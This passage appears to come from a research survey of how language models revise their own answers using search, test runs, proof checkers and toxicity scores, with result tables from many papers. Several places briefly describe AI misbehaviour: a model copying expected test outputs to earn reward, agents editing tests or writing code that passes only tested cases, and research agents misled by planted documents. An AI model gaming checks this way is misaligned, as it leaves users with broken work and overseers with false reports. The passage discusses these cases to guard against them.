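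| Questions and answers written together, in view of the draft | 60.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Each question answered separately, without the draft | 63.7 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| The same, plus an explicit comparison with the draft | 71.4 | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The best version of Chain-of-Verification halved the number of unsupported facts and lost few supported ones, but it didn't add correct facts overall. It thus deletes doubtful claims, which RARR tends not to do. But on lists of people from Wikidata, the average number of correct names fell by more than a third, from 0.59 to 0.38, as precision rose from 0.17 to 0.36. Dhuliawala and colleagues call this a relatively small reduction in correct names.

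Like other self-critique methods, this one can't supply a missing fact. In engineering, a model without up-to-date information may even confirm its own wrong answer, according to *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). The limit also shows in the biography results, where Perplexity's search-based system scored only 61.6 overall but did better than Chain-of-Verification on very rare facts. Dhuliawala and colleagues themselves suggest adding a search step.

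### FIDES: searching for facts instead of questions

Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* that the questions RARR uses as search queries are a weak point, because some are irrelevant and others miss part of the answer. In their example, the passage describes Mount Rainier as one of the world's most dangerous volcanoes, but the question-based approach produces a question about its height.

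Their system, FIDES, splits the answer into sentences, replaces pronouns with the names they refer to, and then splits each sentence into single facts. The names make the facts usable as search queries, as when "It is considered dangerous" becomes "Mount Rainier is considered dangerous." FIDES then closely follows RARR. It retrieves five pages per fact, keeps the best four-sentence snippet, checks for a conflict and edits if it finds one. Finally, it groups the snippets by sentence, so that two sources can jointly support a sentence containing two facts.

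Yan and colleagues judge the evidence in two ways. Recall is the automatic attribution score that Gao and colleagues introduced. Precision is the share of the retrieved text, by length, that comes from snippets supporting at least one sentence, so it penalises a report stuffed with irrelevant sources. AF1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. It doesn't include preservation and so can't be set beside RARR's F1 of 57.0. For a direct comparison, Yan and colleagues ran both systems on the same questions. These are the results for GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions:

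| System | Recall before editing | Recall after editing | Precision after editing | AF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARR | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.514 | 0.534 |
| FIDES | 0.665 | 0.681 | 0.751 | 0.714 |

Averaged over the test sets, FIDES scored 0.13 to 0.19 higher in AF1 than RARR, depending on the language model. The advantage came from the search, since FIDES was already well ahead before any editing and its edits then raised recall by less than RARR's did. When Yan and colleagues went back to using questions instead of facts and left the rest of FIDES unchanged, AF1 on Natural Questions fell from 0.714 to 0.602.

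The editing worked much less well. On several test sets, scores stayed the same or fell after revision, and the share of edits that the researchers classed as abnormal ranged from 20% for Llama 3 to 44% for GPT-3.5.

FIDES searches for the claim itself, and the peach example shows how such a search can find a page that repeats a mistake. A false claim with a supporting page counts as a success under AF1, so the score can't show this problem. FIDES is better at finding support, but Yan and colleagues didn't test whether it is better at finding contradictions.

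Later systems have mostly kept the splitting step. *FactCorrector* (2026) uses two earlier correctors as baselines: RAC, which breaks an answer into facts and checks each against retrieved text, and CRITIC, which uses search as one of several tools. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) still uses RARR as a baseline, in one version that uses Bing and another that can see the original article.

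### Citations in long reports

By 2026, AI agents were writing long reports with citations attached, which changed the editing task. The cited source usually exists, but it may not support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 genuine citations in agents' answers to biomedical research questions. One model judge rated 37.4% as fully supporting the claim, 46.7% as supporting part of it, and 15.9% as pointing to the wrong paper. A second judge put the last figure at 10.6%.

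RARR is poorly suited to fixing wrong citations. *AtomCite* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an adapted version on 928 claims with page citations, of which 34.3% were correct. It raised that share to 36.8% and acted on 15.7% of the errors. A wrong page is usually about something else, so it doesn't contradict the claim and the agreement check finds nothing to fix. CiteFix, which can move a citation but can't delete a claim, reached 50.3%.

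AtomCite compares each claim with the text and image of the cited page. If the page supports the claim, the citation stays. If not, the system searches up to two pages in either direction, then moves the citation if it finds support or removes the claim if it doesn't. This raised citation precision to between 87% and 90%, depending on the model, and kept about 92% of the correct claims. However, in about 31% of wrong-page cases, the right page was more than two pages away, so the system removes true claims that only had the wrong page number.

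Many errors are corrected by softening a claim or adding missing information, rather than by changing a citation or deleting the claim. For *DealsFlow* (2026), two reviewers checked 240 cited claims in 20 AI-written reports on potential investments. The sources fully supported 84.2% of the claims, but 14 reports needed correction. Of the 29 corrections, 12 toned down a claim that went further than its evidence, 8 removed or replaced unsupported claims, 6 added important missing information, and only 3 repaired a citation. A check for contradictions would miss most of these errors.

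Newer checkers do look for overstatement. In three repeated runs, the AI auditors in *ScientistCrew* (2026), a system for writing scientific papers, caught every miscitation and exaggerated claim that the researchers had planted, including one that extended a result from one dataset to two. They also raised two false alarms about untouched claims. Natural errors may be harder to spot than planted ones. *KAPPA* (2026), which checks proofs in statistics papers, provides some evidence from real drafts. Its fact-checking agent found errors in every report that its coordinating agent wrote. One draft advised a paper's authors to add an argument, which none of the system's reviews had suggested, and the system replaced the advice with the reviews' conclusions. This checker had an easier job than RARR because it could compare the report with the system's own records instead of judging web pages.

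Preserving good content is harder in a long report. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five research agents to revise their reports in response to feedback. The agents made over 90% of the requested edits but damaged 16–28% of the content that was already satisfactory, and their citations became less reliable. Having a separate model make the revisions reduced the damage. For OpenAI's research agent, it cut the share of damaged content from 29.6% to 10.7% when the feedback asked for missing information. However, the share of cited claims with real support fell 30.4 points from the first draft, compared with 22.2 points when the agent revised its own report. These results make RARR's strict limit on edit size look more sensible, although a limit of 50 characters would rule out adding a missing section.

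Misleading sources remain a problem too. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted documents supporting a false conclusion among the sources available to research agents. None of the agents' reports adopted the false conclusion without a planted document, but an average of 54.7% did with one. The documents were not especially subtle, since they kept only those that five models, each with access to a search engine, had identified as misleading when asked to check them.

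They then tried a remedy much like RARR, in which an agent with a search tool checked the finished report claim by claim and revised it. In the system they tested, this cut the share of reports adopting the false conclusion from 60–76% to 20–58%, depending on the model. The checker searched the same collection, including the planted documents. With one model, Intern-S1-Pro, prompting the agent to verify its evidence during the research lowered the rate to 57%, but adding the final check raised it to 62%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the checker may have found the misleading documents again and accepted them.

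## Repairing code from test results and error messages: self-debugging

Code can be checked more directly than a factual claim because a computer can run it. A search engine returns what people have written about a claim, some of which is irrelevant or wrong. Running a program shows how that exact program behaves, takes very little computation, and usually gives the same result every time.

Faulty programs are also often close to correct. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, found that models' first database queries tended to contain small mistakes, such as a missing condition or column, and were rarely completely wrong. A repair could therefore keep most of the query.

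### How Self-Debugging works

Chen and colleagues' method, Self-Debugging, needs no extra training. Instead, the model follows a few worked examples of debugging in its prompt. Each turn has up to three steps, in which the model writes a program, explains it in plain language, and receives feedback on whether it is correct. The feedback comes from tests if the task has any, and otherwise from the model's own judgement. The loop stops when the feedback is positive or after ten turns, although most successful repairs took no more than three.

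In the notation for the general loop, the critique now has two parts:

c(t) = (u(t), e(t)), where u(t) = run(y(t)) and e(t) ~ π(· | x, y(t))

Here u(t) is the result of running the program and e(t) is the model's explanation of it. Only u(t) can bring in information from outside the model. Chen and colleagues compared four types of feedback:

| Feedback | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | One sentence: the program is right, or it is wrong and needs fixing | Tests, or the model if there are none |
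| Unit-test result | The failing test, with the program's actual output or error message | A run of the program |
| Explanation | A description of the code, line by line | The model |
| Trace | A step-by-step account of what the code does on a sample input | The model |

The name "trace" is misleading, because programmers normally use it for a record of a real run, including the values of variables along the way. In Self-Debugging, the model writes the trace itself by working through the code without access to those values, so it can get a step wrong.

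Explanations work on the same principle as "rubber duck debugging", in which a programmer explains code line by line to a toy duck and notices the mistake while talking. An explanation can work without naming the error if it describes the code accurately enough for the model to detect a mismatch with the task.

### From OR to AND to INTERSECT

One of the demonstrations in the prompt uses SQL, a language for querying databases. The question asks which customers have both "On Road" and "Shipped" as an order status. The database has a table of orders, and each order has one customer and one status. The first query looks up each customer's orders and keeps those that meet this condition:

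```
order_status = "On Road" OR order_status = "Shipped"
```

The query runs without an error and returns a name, George, so the output doesn't reveal a problem. The problem shows in the explanation, which describes the result as customers with either status, while the question is about customers with both.

The second query replaces OR with AND and returns an empty table. The database applies the condition to one order at a time, and no order has two statuses, so AND is the wrong translation of "both" here, although it looks like a direct one. The explanation describes the two conditions as mutually exclusive.

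The third query finds the customers with an "On Road" order and those with a "Shipped" order, then uses INTERSECT to keep the names on both lists. The feedback is that this version is correct. It would still wrongly return "George" if two customers had that name, one with only an "On Road" order and the other with only a "Shipped" order, because the query compares names instead of customer numbers.

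The method also repaired queries of this kind in the tests. When asked for countries where English and French are both official languages, the model first wrote a query for countries where people speak both. After explaining the query, it added the missing condition that each language be official.

### Results with no tests, one test and ten tests

Chen and colleagues evaluated Self-Debugging on three tasks that allow different amounts of checking.

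Spider, the SQL task, has no tests, so the model has to judge from the first rows of each query's result whether the query answers the question. MBPP consists of short Python problems with three tests each. The model sees one test, and the other two stay hidden until grading.

In the TransCoder benchmark, the model translates 560 C++ functions into Python, and each function has ten tests, all visible. The loop revises a program only if it fails a test, and the same ten tests determine the final score. This is oracle stopping, but it is realistic here because anyone with the original C++ program can run it to get the expected outputs.

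The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The model called Codex is a later version of the one described earlier.

| Feedback | Codex, Spider | GPT-4, MBPP | Codex, TransCoder | GPT-4, TransCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first program) | 81.3 | 72.8 | 80.4 | 77.3 |
| Bare verdict | 81.3 | 78.8 | 89.3 | 80.9 |
| Test result | – | 80.6 | 91.6 | 88.8 |
| Test result and explanation | 84.1 (explanation only) | 80.4 | 92.5 | 90.4 |
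| Test result and trace | – | 80.2 | 87.9 | 89.5 |

Gains were largest where the model had the most ways to check its code. Codex improved by 12.1 points on TransCoder and by 2.8 on Spider, where the other three models gained at most 1.1. But the tasks differ in other ways, so this pattern alone isn't enough to conclude that the tests caused the larger gains.

The value of detailed feedback varied by model. On TransCoder, Codex gained 12.1 points, 8.9 of them from being told only whether its code was correct. GPT-4 gained only 3.6 points from that verdict and about 8 more from seeing the failing test. Explanations added little once test results were available, and Codex scored lower with the trace than with the verdict alone.

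One repair that required the test result involves a C++ function that converts a character to a digit by subtracting the character '0' from it. C++ treats characters as numbers, so this works. The Python translation copied the subtraction, and Python doesn't allow one string to be subtracted from another. The feedback included the failing test, the faulty line and the error message:

```
TypeError: unsupported operand type(s) for -: 'str' and 'str'
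```

The model then used Python's `ord` function to convert both characters to numbers before subtracting. When it was told only that the translation was wrong, it failed to fix the bug. More than 30% of the successful TransCoder repairs dealt with such differences between the two languages.

Sometimes the model wrote a new program instead of repairing the first one. One MBPP problem asks for a run-length encoding, which records the length of each run of consecutive equal values. The first program counted each value's appearances in the whole list, and the revision shares almost nothing with it. Chen and colleagues observed that explanations matter less in such cases because the model starts over. Even without debugging, having Codex explain the C++ code before translating it raised accuracy by 2–3%.

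### Removing the tests

Chen and colleagues then repeated the TransCoder and MBPP experiments without running any code. The model had to judge its own programs, with or without an explanation or trace. On TransCoder, GPT-4's first programs scored 77.3%. Its best score after revision was 78.4% without running the code and 90.4% with the test results, so more than nine-tenths of the gain depended on running the code.

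GPT-3.5 stayed at 89.1% on TransCoder with every type of feedback. On MBPP, Codex fell from 61.4% to 57.6% when its only feedback was its own judgment of whether its code was correct. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to overconfidence in their first programs. GPT-4 still kept 3.6 points of its 7.8-point gain on MBPP, so self-critique had some value there.

In this experiment, the trace was always the best type of feedback or tied for best. Tracing the code's execution without running it is apparently useful when the code can't be run, but it is a weak substitute for running it. The name "Self-Debugging" overstates the model's role, because most of the improvement on tasks with tests came from the interpreter.

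### RLEF: training a model to use execution feedback

MBPP problems are short. On difficult problems, models from 2024 that hadn't been trained to use test results made little use of them. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested models on CodeContests, a set of programming-competition problems. Each model could write up to three programs per problem and submit one. It either wrote them independently or saw the test results for each failed program before writing the next.

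| Model | Independent programs (% solved) | With feedback (% solved) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after RLEF | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B after RLEF | 30.3 | 40.1 |
| GPT-4o | 25.3 | 24.3 |

Before training, feedback lowered the scores of GPT-4o and the smaller Llama model. The Llama models often submitted the same program again, even though the feedback described the error.

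RLEF (reinforcement learning with execution feedback) trains a model on the whole conversation. The model reads a problem and writes a program, and the system runs it on a few public tests. If any test fails, the system adds the failing input, the expected output and the actual output or error to the conversation, and asks for another attempt. The conversation ends when the program passes the public tests or after the third attempt. The system then runs the final program on private tests, which the model never sees.

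The reward r is 1 if the final program passes every test, public and private, and −1 if it fails any. A response without valid code costs 0.2. Writing y(t) for a response, h(t) for the conversation before it, π for the model in training and ρ for the original model, the full reward at each step is

R(t) = r(t) − β log[π(y(t) | h(t)) / ρ(y(t) | h(t))]

with β set to 0.05. The second term discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour. The private tests are there because the feedback reveals the expected outputs of the public ones, which a model could otherwise copy into its program to earn the reward.

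Unlike SCoRe, RLEF has no bonus for improving between attempts. A wrong but valid first program is not penalized if a later one passes. This may be why the 8B model got worse at writing independent programs while improving by more than five points with feedback.

In one conversation, the trained 70B model used feedback to fix first a wrong answer and then a slow program. The task was to find the largest remainder from dividing a by b, where both lie between l and r and a is at least b. The model's first program printed half of r, rounded down. For the range 8 to 26 this gives 13, but the expected answer in the feedback was 12. If the range is wide enough, the formula is right when r is odd and one too high when r is even. The second program tried every possible b, which could take up to a billion steps, and the feedback was that it took too long. The third calculated the best b directly,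 as l or half of r plus one, whichever was larger, and passed all the tests.

### What RLEF taught the models

The paper reports a score of 40.1% for the 70B model in its main results, but 38.0% in some other places. Both are higher than the 29% solved by AlphaCodium, a system that used GPT-4 with up to 100 samples per problem.

A little under half of RLEF's improvement came from practising competition problems. Gehring and colleagues trained another copy of the 70B model to write single programs, with no feedback during training. When they tested it with feedback, it solved 32.9% of problems, compared with 27.5% for the original model and 40.1% for RLEF.

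The researchers fine-tuned a 70B model on 313,639 successful conversations, but it solved 27.2% of the problems, no better than before. Kumar and colleagues had the same trouble with fine-tuning on corrections.

To test whether the trained models used the feedback, Gehring and colleagues replaced it with the test results of a faulty program for an unrelated problem. The loop still stopped if a program passed the real public tests. The models repaired far fewer errors than with real feedback, and the gap widened as they received more turns. However, their chance of solving a problem at least once in ten conversations fell only slightly, because they could still write a series of different programs, one of which might be right. RLEF thus taught the models both to repair specific errors and to vary their guesses more.

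Training without feedback also removed most of the benefit. An 8B model that had to make three attempts without test results solved 10.9% of the problems, compared with 16.0% for the full method.

The skill carried over to simpler programming problems with differently worded feedback. On an extended version of HumanEval, RLEF raised the 70B model's score with feedback from 75.0% to 80.4%. But it added only about four points on CodeContests when the model could generate up to 100 programs per problem and submit up to ten. Training also took a lot of compute, about 20 hours on 2,304 GPUs for the larger model.

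### Proof assistants

A program can pass its tests and still be wrong, whereas a proof assistant accepts a formal mathematical proof only if it is valid. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a theorem is a type and a proof is a program of that type, so checking a proof resembles compiling a program. If the proof fails, Lean returns error messages.

The guarantee covers the theorem as written in Lean, which may differ from the one its writer intended. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *Goedel-Prover-V2* that, in a sample from an earlier dataset, over 80% of the problems that remained unsolved had faulty formal statements.

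Goedel-Prover-V2 is a pair of open models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each model reasons at length and writes a complete proof. If the Lean proof checker rejects it, the system returns the errors to the model, which revises the proof up to twice. Lin and colleagues trained the models to do this, first on examples of corrections and then by reinforcement learning, where half the tasks were to write a new proof and half were to make a first correction.

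The tests allowed 32 attempts per problem. Lean's feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 88.1% to 90.4% on MiniF2F, a set of school-competition problems. On PutnamBench, a set of 644 university-competition problems, the number solved rose from 43 to 57. The MiniF2F gain looks small partly because few problems were left to solve. Without corrections, the model needed about 128 attempts per problem to reach the same MiniF2F score, although each corrected attempt can include three proofs.

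Lin and colleagues also allowed up to five revisions and a longer prompt, which raised the success rate on MiniF2F to 92.7%, slightly above the 92.2% that the model reached with 8,192 fresh attempts. When they removed the error messages but still let the model revise, performance fell significantly, which is good evidence that the model used the content of the messages and didn't just benefit from trying again. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the prompt lowered performance slightly.

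### Why proof errors are learnable

Li, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Compile to Compress*, offer an explanation for the value of Lean's messages. Models can write an endless variety of wrong proofs, but Lean reports a small number of error types. For one 8-billion-parameter prover, three types made up just over half of all errors on MiniF2F:

| Message | Meaning | Share of errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
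| "linarith failed to find a contradiction" | An automatic step for linear equations and inequalities did not succeed | 22.6 |
| "unknown identifier" | The proof uses a name that Lean doesn't recognise | 16.3 |
| "unsolved goals" | The proof ends with something still unproved | 13.6 |

Many different failed proofs produce the same error message, and Li and colleagues argue that these proofs often need similar repairs. A model can then apply what it learned from one failed proof to a failed proof of a different theorem. But the messages leave out much of the mathematics. An "unsolved goals" error, for example, could mean that one line is missing or that the whole approach is hopeless.

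They trained provers on pairs of failed and successful proofs, each pair linked by a written analysis of the errors. At each revision, the prompt includes only the latest proof and its errors. This keeps the prompt short but gives up the slight benefit that Lin and colleagues found in keeping earlier reasoning.

The system also chooses between repairing a failed proof and starting again. A second model gives each option a value V, and the system picks an option with probability proportional to exp(V). Li and colleagues trained this second model to rank later steps of a successful repair above earlier ones, and a fresh start above failed proofs that were never successfully repaired. Making more fresh attempts does not always solve more problems. The original 8B prover solved 10 PutnamBench problems with 64 attempts at each, and also 10 with 256. Li and colleagues report that their method gave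 the best published PutnamBench results for provers of about 8 and 32 billion parameters with comparable computing budgets.

*Gödel's Poetry* (2025) describes a system that uses Goedel-Prover-V2 to attempt a proof and correct it. If this fails, the system splits the theorem into smaller statements and tries to prove each one. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) examines models that predict Lean's feedback. These predictions are a formal counterpart to the execution traces that a model writes in Self-Debugging without running the code.

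### Exact checkers outside mathematics

An exact checker may test only part of what a user wants. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues, 2026) evaluated four models, including GPT-5.2 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on turning written descriptions into SysMLv2, a language for engineering designs. A commercial checker tested each file for errors such as references to missing parts, and the loop returned the checker's messages to the model until none remained.

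Only 51.16% of the 604 first drafts passed, but the rest all passed eventually, most after a few repairs. This is impressive evidence that current models can act on precise error messages. But passing only means that engineering software will accept the file, so one that models a blood glucose meter could pass with its battery alarm missing.

### Coding agents in 2026

Coding agents apply the same loop to whole software projects. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, edit them and run commands. OpenAI's agent, Codex, has the same name as the company's older model. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that the model either requests a tool call or ends the loop by writing a message to the user. When the model requests a call, the software carries it out, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

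In Self-Debugging, a fixed procedure runs the tests after each draft. A Codex model instead chooses which commands to run and when to stop, and it may make hundreds of tool calls before replying. It can run one test, read the file named in the error, search for other uses of a function and then make an edit. It can also stop without running the tests, so its training and instructions have to get it to run them routinely.

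According to *Introducing Codex* (2025), OpenAI used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks to train codex-1, the first Codex agent model, to run tests repeatedly until they passed. This resembles RLEF, though OpenAI gives no details of the reward. The model's standing instructions also require it to run every check listed in a project's AGENTS.md file after any change, even a simple edit to the documentation. OpenAI still tells users to review all the code themselves.

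In *Best practices*, Anthropic similarly advises users of its agent, Claude Code, to provide a check that the agent can run, such as a test suite, a build or a screenshot to compare with a design. Without one, the agent stops when the work looks finished, and the user has to find the mistakes. Users can also set up a "Stop hook", a script that runs the check whenever the agent tries to finish and sends it back to work if the check fails. After eight consecutive failures, the agent is allowed to stop anyway.

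Execution helps less when there is no expected result to check against. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, studied his own company's agent on 400 spreadsheet tasks. The system recalculated each edited spreadsheet, and a small trained model compared the values with the user's instructions. The full agent scored 11 points higher than its underlying model alone, but this checking step contributed only 1.5 of those points. It detected about a fifth of the failed tasks and repaired about three-quarters of those. The recalculation was exact, but a model still had to determine whether the values were what the user wanted.

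For bug fixes, Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* recommends that the agent first write a test that reproduces the bug. The user confirms that the test fails for the right reason and saves it. The agent then changes the code, while a hook prevents it from editing the test files. A test that failed before the change and passes afterwards is much better evidence than the agent's own assurance. Anthropic calls it proof that the bug is gone, which is too strong because an agent may write code that satisfies only the tested cases.

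During a long repair session, each failed attempt and error message stays in the prompt, and Anthropic warns that the model's performance declines as the prompt fills up. Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a set length. Anthropic recommends that users clear the session after two failed corrections of the same problem and start again with a prompt that includes what they have learned.

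## One loop for many tools: CRITIC

In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) propose a single procedure for checks like RARR's searches and Self-Debugging's test runs. The model checks its answer with an outside tool suited to the task, then corrects the answer. They tried this with Google search, a Python interpreter, and Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity. The method needs a few worked examples in the prompt but no training. They also ran every task without the tool, which shows how much of each gain came from it.

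### The algorithm

The procedure takes a task x, a prompt p, a model π, a set of tools T and a maximum number of corrections n.

1. Draw a first answer: y(0) ~ π(· | p, x).
2. Check the current answer with the tools and produce a critique: c(t) ~ π(· | p, x, y(t), T).
3. If the critique finds the answer correct, return y(t) and stop.
4. Otherwise draw a correction: y(t+1) ~ π(· | p, x, y(t), c(t)).
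5. Repeat from step 2. After n corrections, return y(n).

The T in step 2 distinguishes CRITIC from self-critique. For a factual question, the prompt includes "What's the problem with the above answer?" and the model begins a critique that contains a search query. The software runs the search and pastes the result directly after the query. The model then continues the critique with the result in its context. The entire critique, including both the model's remarks and the tool's output, goes into the prompt for the correction.

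Gou and colleagues chose the tool for each task in advance. They also used more specific stopping rules than step 3:

| Task | Tool | Maximum corrections | Reason to stop early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Google search | 3 | The answer stays the same for two corrections in a row |
| Arithmetic programs | Python interpreter | 4 | The program's result stays the same for two corrections in a row |
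| Toxic text | Perspective API | 4 | The overall toxicity score falls below 10% |

The first two rules detect that the model has settled on an answer, which may still be wrong.

### Google search

The questions came from AmbigNQ (a version of Natural Questions that allows for ambiguity), TriviaQA, and HotpotQA (whose questions require facts from more than one page), with 500 from each. The model first answers from memory. It then checks that the answer is the right type, such as a year, and searches for both the question and the proposed answer. The search tool opens the top Google result and returns up to 400 characters from it.

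In one example, the model was asked who leads the fire service in the English county of Hertfordshire, and it answered Darryl Keen. A search on that claim returned a page describing Keen as the retired chief, in office until July 2021. The model then searched for his successor and found that Alex Woodman had taken over that September. Its corrected answer gave both names with their dates.

The benchmark gave this good correction a low score because its answer key still listed only Keen. The score, F1, measures how many words an answer shares with the key:

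F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the answer's words that appear in the key, and R is the share of the key's words that appear in the answer. The correction has ten words, including both words in the key, so P is 0.2, R is 1 and F1 is 0.33.

The table gives average F1 scores for ChatGPT, out of 100. In the version without search, the model used the same prompt but wrote the "evidence" itself.

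| Question set | First answer | CRITIC with search | CRITIC without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 64.3 | 74.9 | 67.3 |
| TriviaQA | 79.2 | 81.7 | 79.9 |
| HotpotQA | 42.8 | 52.9 | 46.1 |

The average gain was 7.7 points with search and 2.3 without, so about 70% of the gain came from search. With text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, the average gain was 5.6 points with search and zero without. Search helped least on TriviaQA, where ChatGPT could already answer most of the questions. Voting among ten sampled answers, without search, scored 81.3 there.

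Searching after answering also worked better than searching first. ReAct, in which the model uses the same search tool while working out its answer, scored 8.2 points lower than CRITIC on average. On TriviaQA, ReAct scored 69.8, well below the model's score when answering from memory.

Search helped partly because ChatGPT judged its own answers poorly from memory. On HotpotQA, it correctly classified them as right or wrong 54.0% of the time from memory and 76.5% with search. On TriviaQA, its accuracy from memory was 83.8%, below the 86.4% it would have scored by calling every answer correct.

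The model can still misuse good evidence. In one example, it was asked for the home city of the conference in which the Tennessee Volunteers play football. It correctly answered Birmingham, and a search confirmed this. In its critique, the model then misread the question as asking where the team plays, and it changed its answer to Knoxville.

Some of the successes are also doubtful. Another question asks whether Badly Drawn Boy, a solo musician, or the band Wolf Alice has more instruments per person. The model found four musicians who had played with Badly Drawn Boy and treated this as a ratio of four instruments to one person. It then decided that the four members of Wolf Alice had a ratio of one to one. The final answer, Badly Drawn Boy, matches the answer key. Gou and colleagues present the case as a repair of faulty reasoning, but the new reasoning is no better than the old.

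The CRITIC paper also reports a manual review of a sample of HotpotQA answers that the benchmark had marked wrong. Invented or misread facts caused 36% of the errors before correction and 7% after it. About half of the remaining errors were answers that the reviewers accepted but the answer key did not, and another 10% were correct answers that CRITIC had changed to wrong ones.

### A Python interpreter

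For arithmetic, the model writes a short program that solves a word problem. The interpreter runs it and adds the result to the critique, or an error message if the program crashes or runs for too long. Unlike the tests in Self-Debugging, the interpreter supplies no expected result, so the model has to decide whether the number makes sense.

In one problem, the task is to find how many guests would make two party venues cost the same. The first costs $200 plus $5 per guest for food, and the second costs $25 per guest with food included. The model's first program crashed. The second divided 200 by 30 and returned 6.67. The critique was that the number of guests must be whole, and the third program divided 200 by 20 to get the correct answer, 10. The critique did not identify the second program's mistake, which was adding the two prices per guest instead of subtracting $5 from $25.

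The next table gives the percentage of problems solved. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, SVAMP contains simpler ones, and TabMWP contains problems that come with a table of data.

| Model | Problems | First program | CRITIC with interpreter | CRITIC without interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GSM8K | 72.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| | SVAMP | 82.0 | 83.3 | 82.0 |
| | TabMWP | 75.0 | 89.0 | 87.0 |
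| text-davinci-003 | GSM8K | 70.1 | 72.2 | 68.3 |
| | SVAMP | 84.0 | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| | TabMWP | 64.6 | 87.6 | 84.9 |

The interpreter helped much less than search did. On GSM8K, ChatGPT gained 5.7 points with the interpreter and 4.5 without it. On SVAMP, text-davinci-003 lost 3.3 points with or without it.

ChatGPT's errors on GSM8K show why. Of its 1,319 first programs, 363 were wrong, but only 21 of those produced an error message. Another 61 returned an implausible result, such as a negative number of objects. The other 281 ran normally and returned a believable wrong answer, so the interpreter gave no useful feedback on them. CRITIC repaired 117 of the wrong programs, but only seven of those 117 had produced an error message. It also broke 41 programs that had been right, leaving a net gain of 76 problems.

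Some of the repairs didn't depend on the critique either. The prompt's worked examples give a "better solution" even when the critique finds nothing wrong, which encourages the model to rewrite correct programs too. In one problem, 20% of a dance class take contemporary dance, 25% of the remaining students take jazz, and the rest take hip-hop. The first program subtracted both percentages from 100 and returned 55. In its critique, the model judged every line correct, but it wrote a new program anyway, which returned the correct answer, 60.

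### Perspective API

Perspective API gives a text an overall toxicity score and separate scores for six attributes, such as insult and profanity. CRITIC puts the highest-scoring attribute into a sentence template, for example "The text has 39% toxicity of insult". The model then writes a different continuation.

Gou and colleagues took 1,000 harmless sentence openings from a set built to draw out toxic continuations, and generated 25 continuations of each. They mainly measured the share of openings for which at least one continuation scored above 50% for toxicity. CRITIC reduced this share from 0.192 to 0.040 for ChatGPT. When the model scored its own text instead of using the tool, the share rose to 0.223, so the whole improvement depended on the tool. The text remained about as fluent and varied as before.

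However, the same API supplied the feedback and scored the results, which makes it an oracle in the strict sense. The loop revises a text until the API rates it below 10%, and the test then counts texts that the API rates above 50%, so a large improvement is almost guaranteed. The result shows that a model can lower the API's score, but the paper includes no human ratings of whether people would find the text less toxic. It also doesn't compare CRITIC with drawing new continuations until one falls below 10%.

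One failed case shows that a lower toxicity score doesn't always mean better text. A continuation about the Darwin Awards, a joke prize for people who die foolishly, mentioned a man in Belgium who "was killed". The API flagged this as a threat. The model eventually changed the phrase to "was down it", which is meaningless, and the toxicity score fell from 0.339 to 0.255. The API then flagged flirtation, although the text contained none, and the next revision scored 0.629.

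According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the API will shut down after December 31, 2026. After that, nobody will be able to repeat the experiment with the original tool.

The three tools differed in how much new information they gave the model. Perspective API provided the grade itself, and Google provided facts that the model lacked. The interpreter could only run the model's own program, including its mistakes, and return the result.

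### CRITIC*: correcting only the wrong answers

Gou and colleagues also report results for CRITIC*, a version that uses the answer key to correct only wrong answers, so it can't spoil a right one. ChatGPT's average gain on the factual questions rose from 7.7 to 12.4 points, and its GSM8K score rose from 78.2% to 83.9%. For text-davinci-003 on SVAMP, the 3.3-point loss became a 7-point gain. This difference suggests that ordinary CRITIC had broken correct programs for about 10% of the problems. These scores use oracle stopping, so they overstate what a user without the answer key could expect.

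Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, group tool use and repeated sampling as ways to improve an answer by using more computation. Gou and colleagues compared the two on the factual questions by testing CRITIC* against rejection sampling, which drew fresh answers and used the answer key to pick the best one. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the key, first for CRITIC* and then for rejection sampling. LLaMA-2 is a family of open models from Meta.

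| Model | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 69.6 / 60.9 | 80.9 / 82.0 | 44.3 / 42.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.8 / 53.6 | 77.0 / 72.4 | 43.1 / 40.3 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 52.3 / 46.7 | 57.5 / 56.6 | 28.6 / 30.2 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 57.5 / 48.7 | 59.5 / 75.0 | 32.5 / 36.3 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 71.0 / 63.5 | 74.0 / 76.0 | 39.5 / 44.2 |

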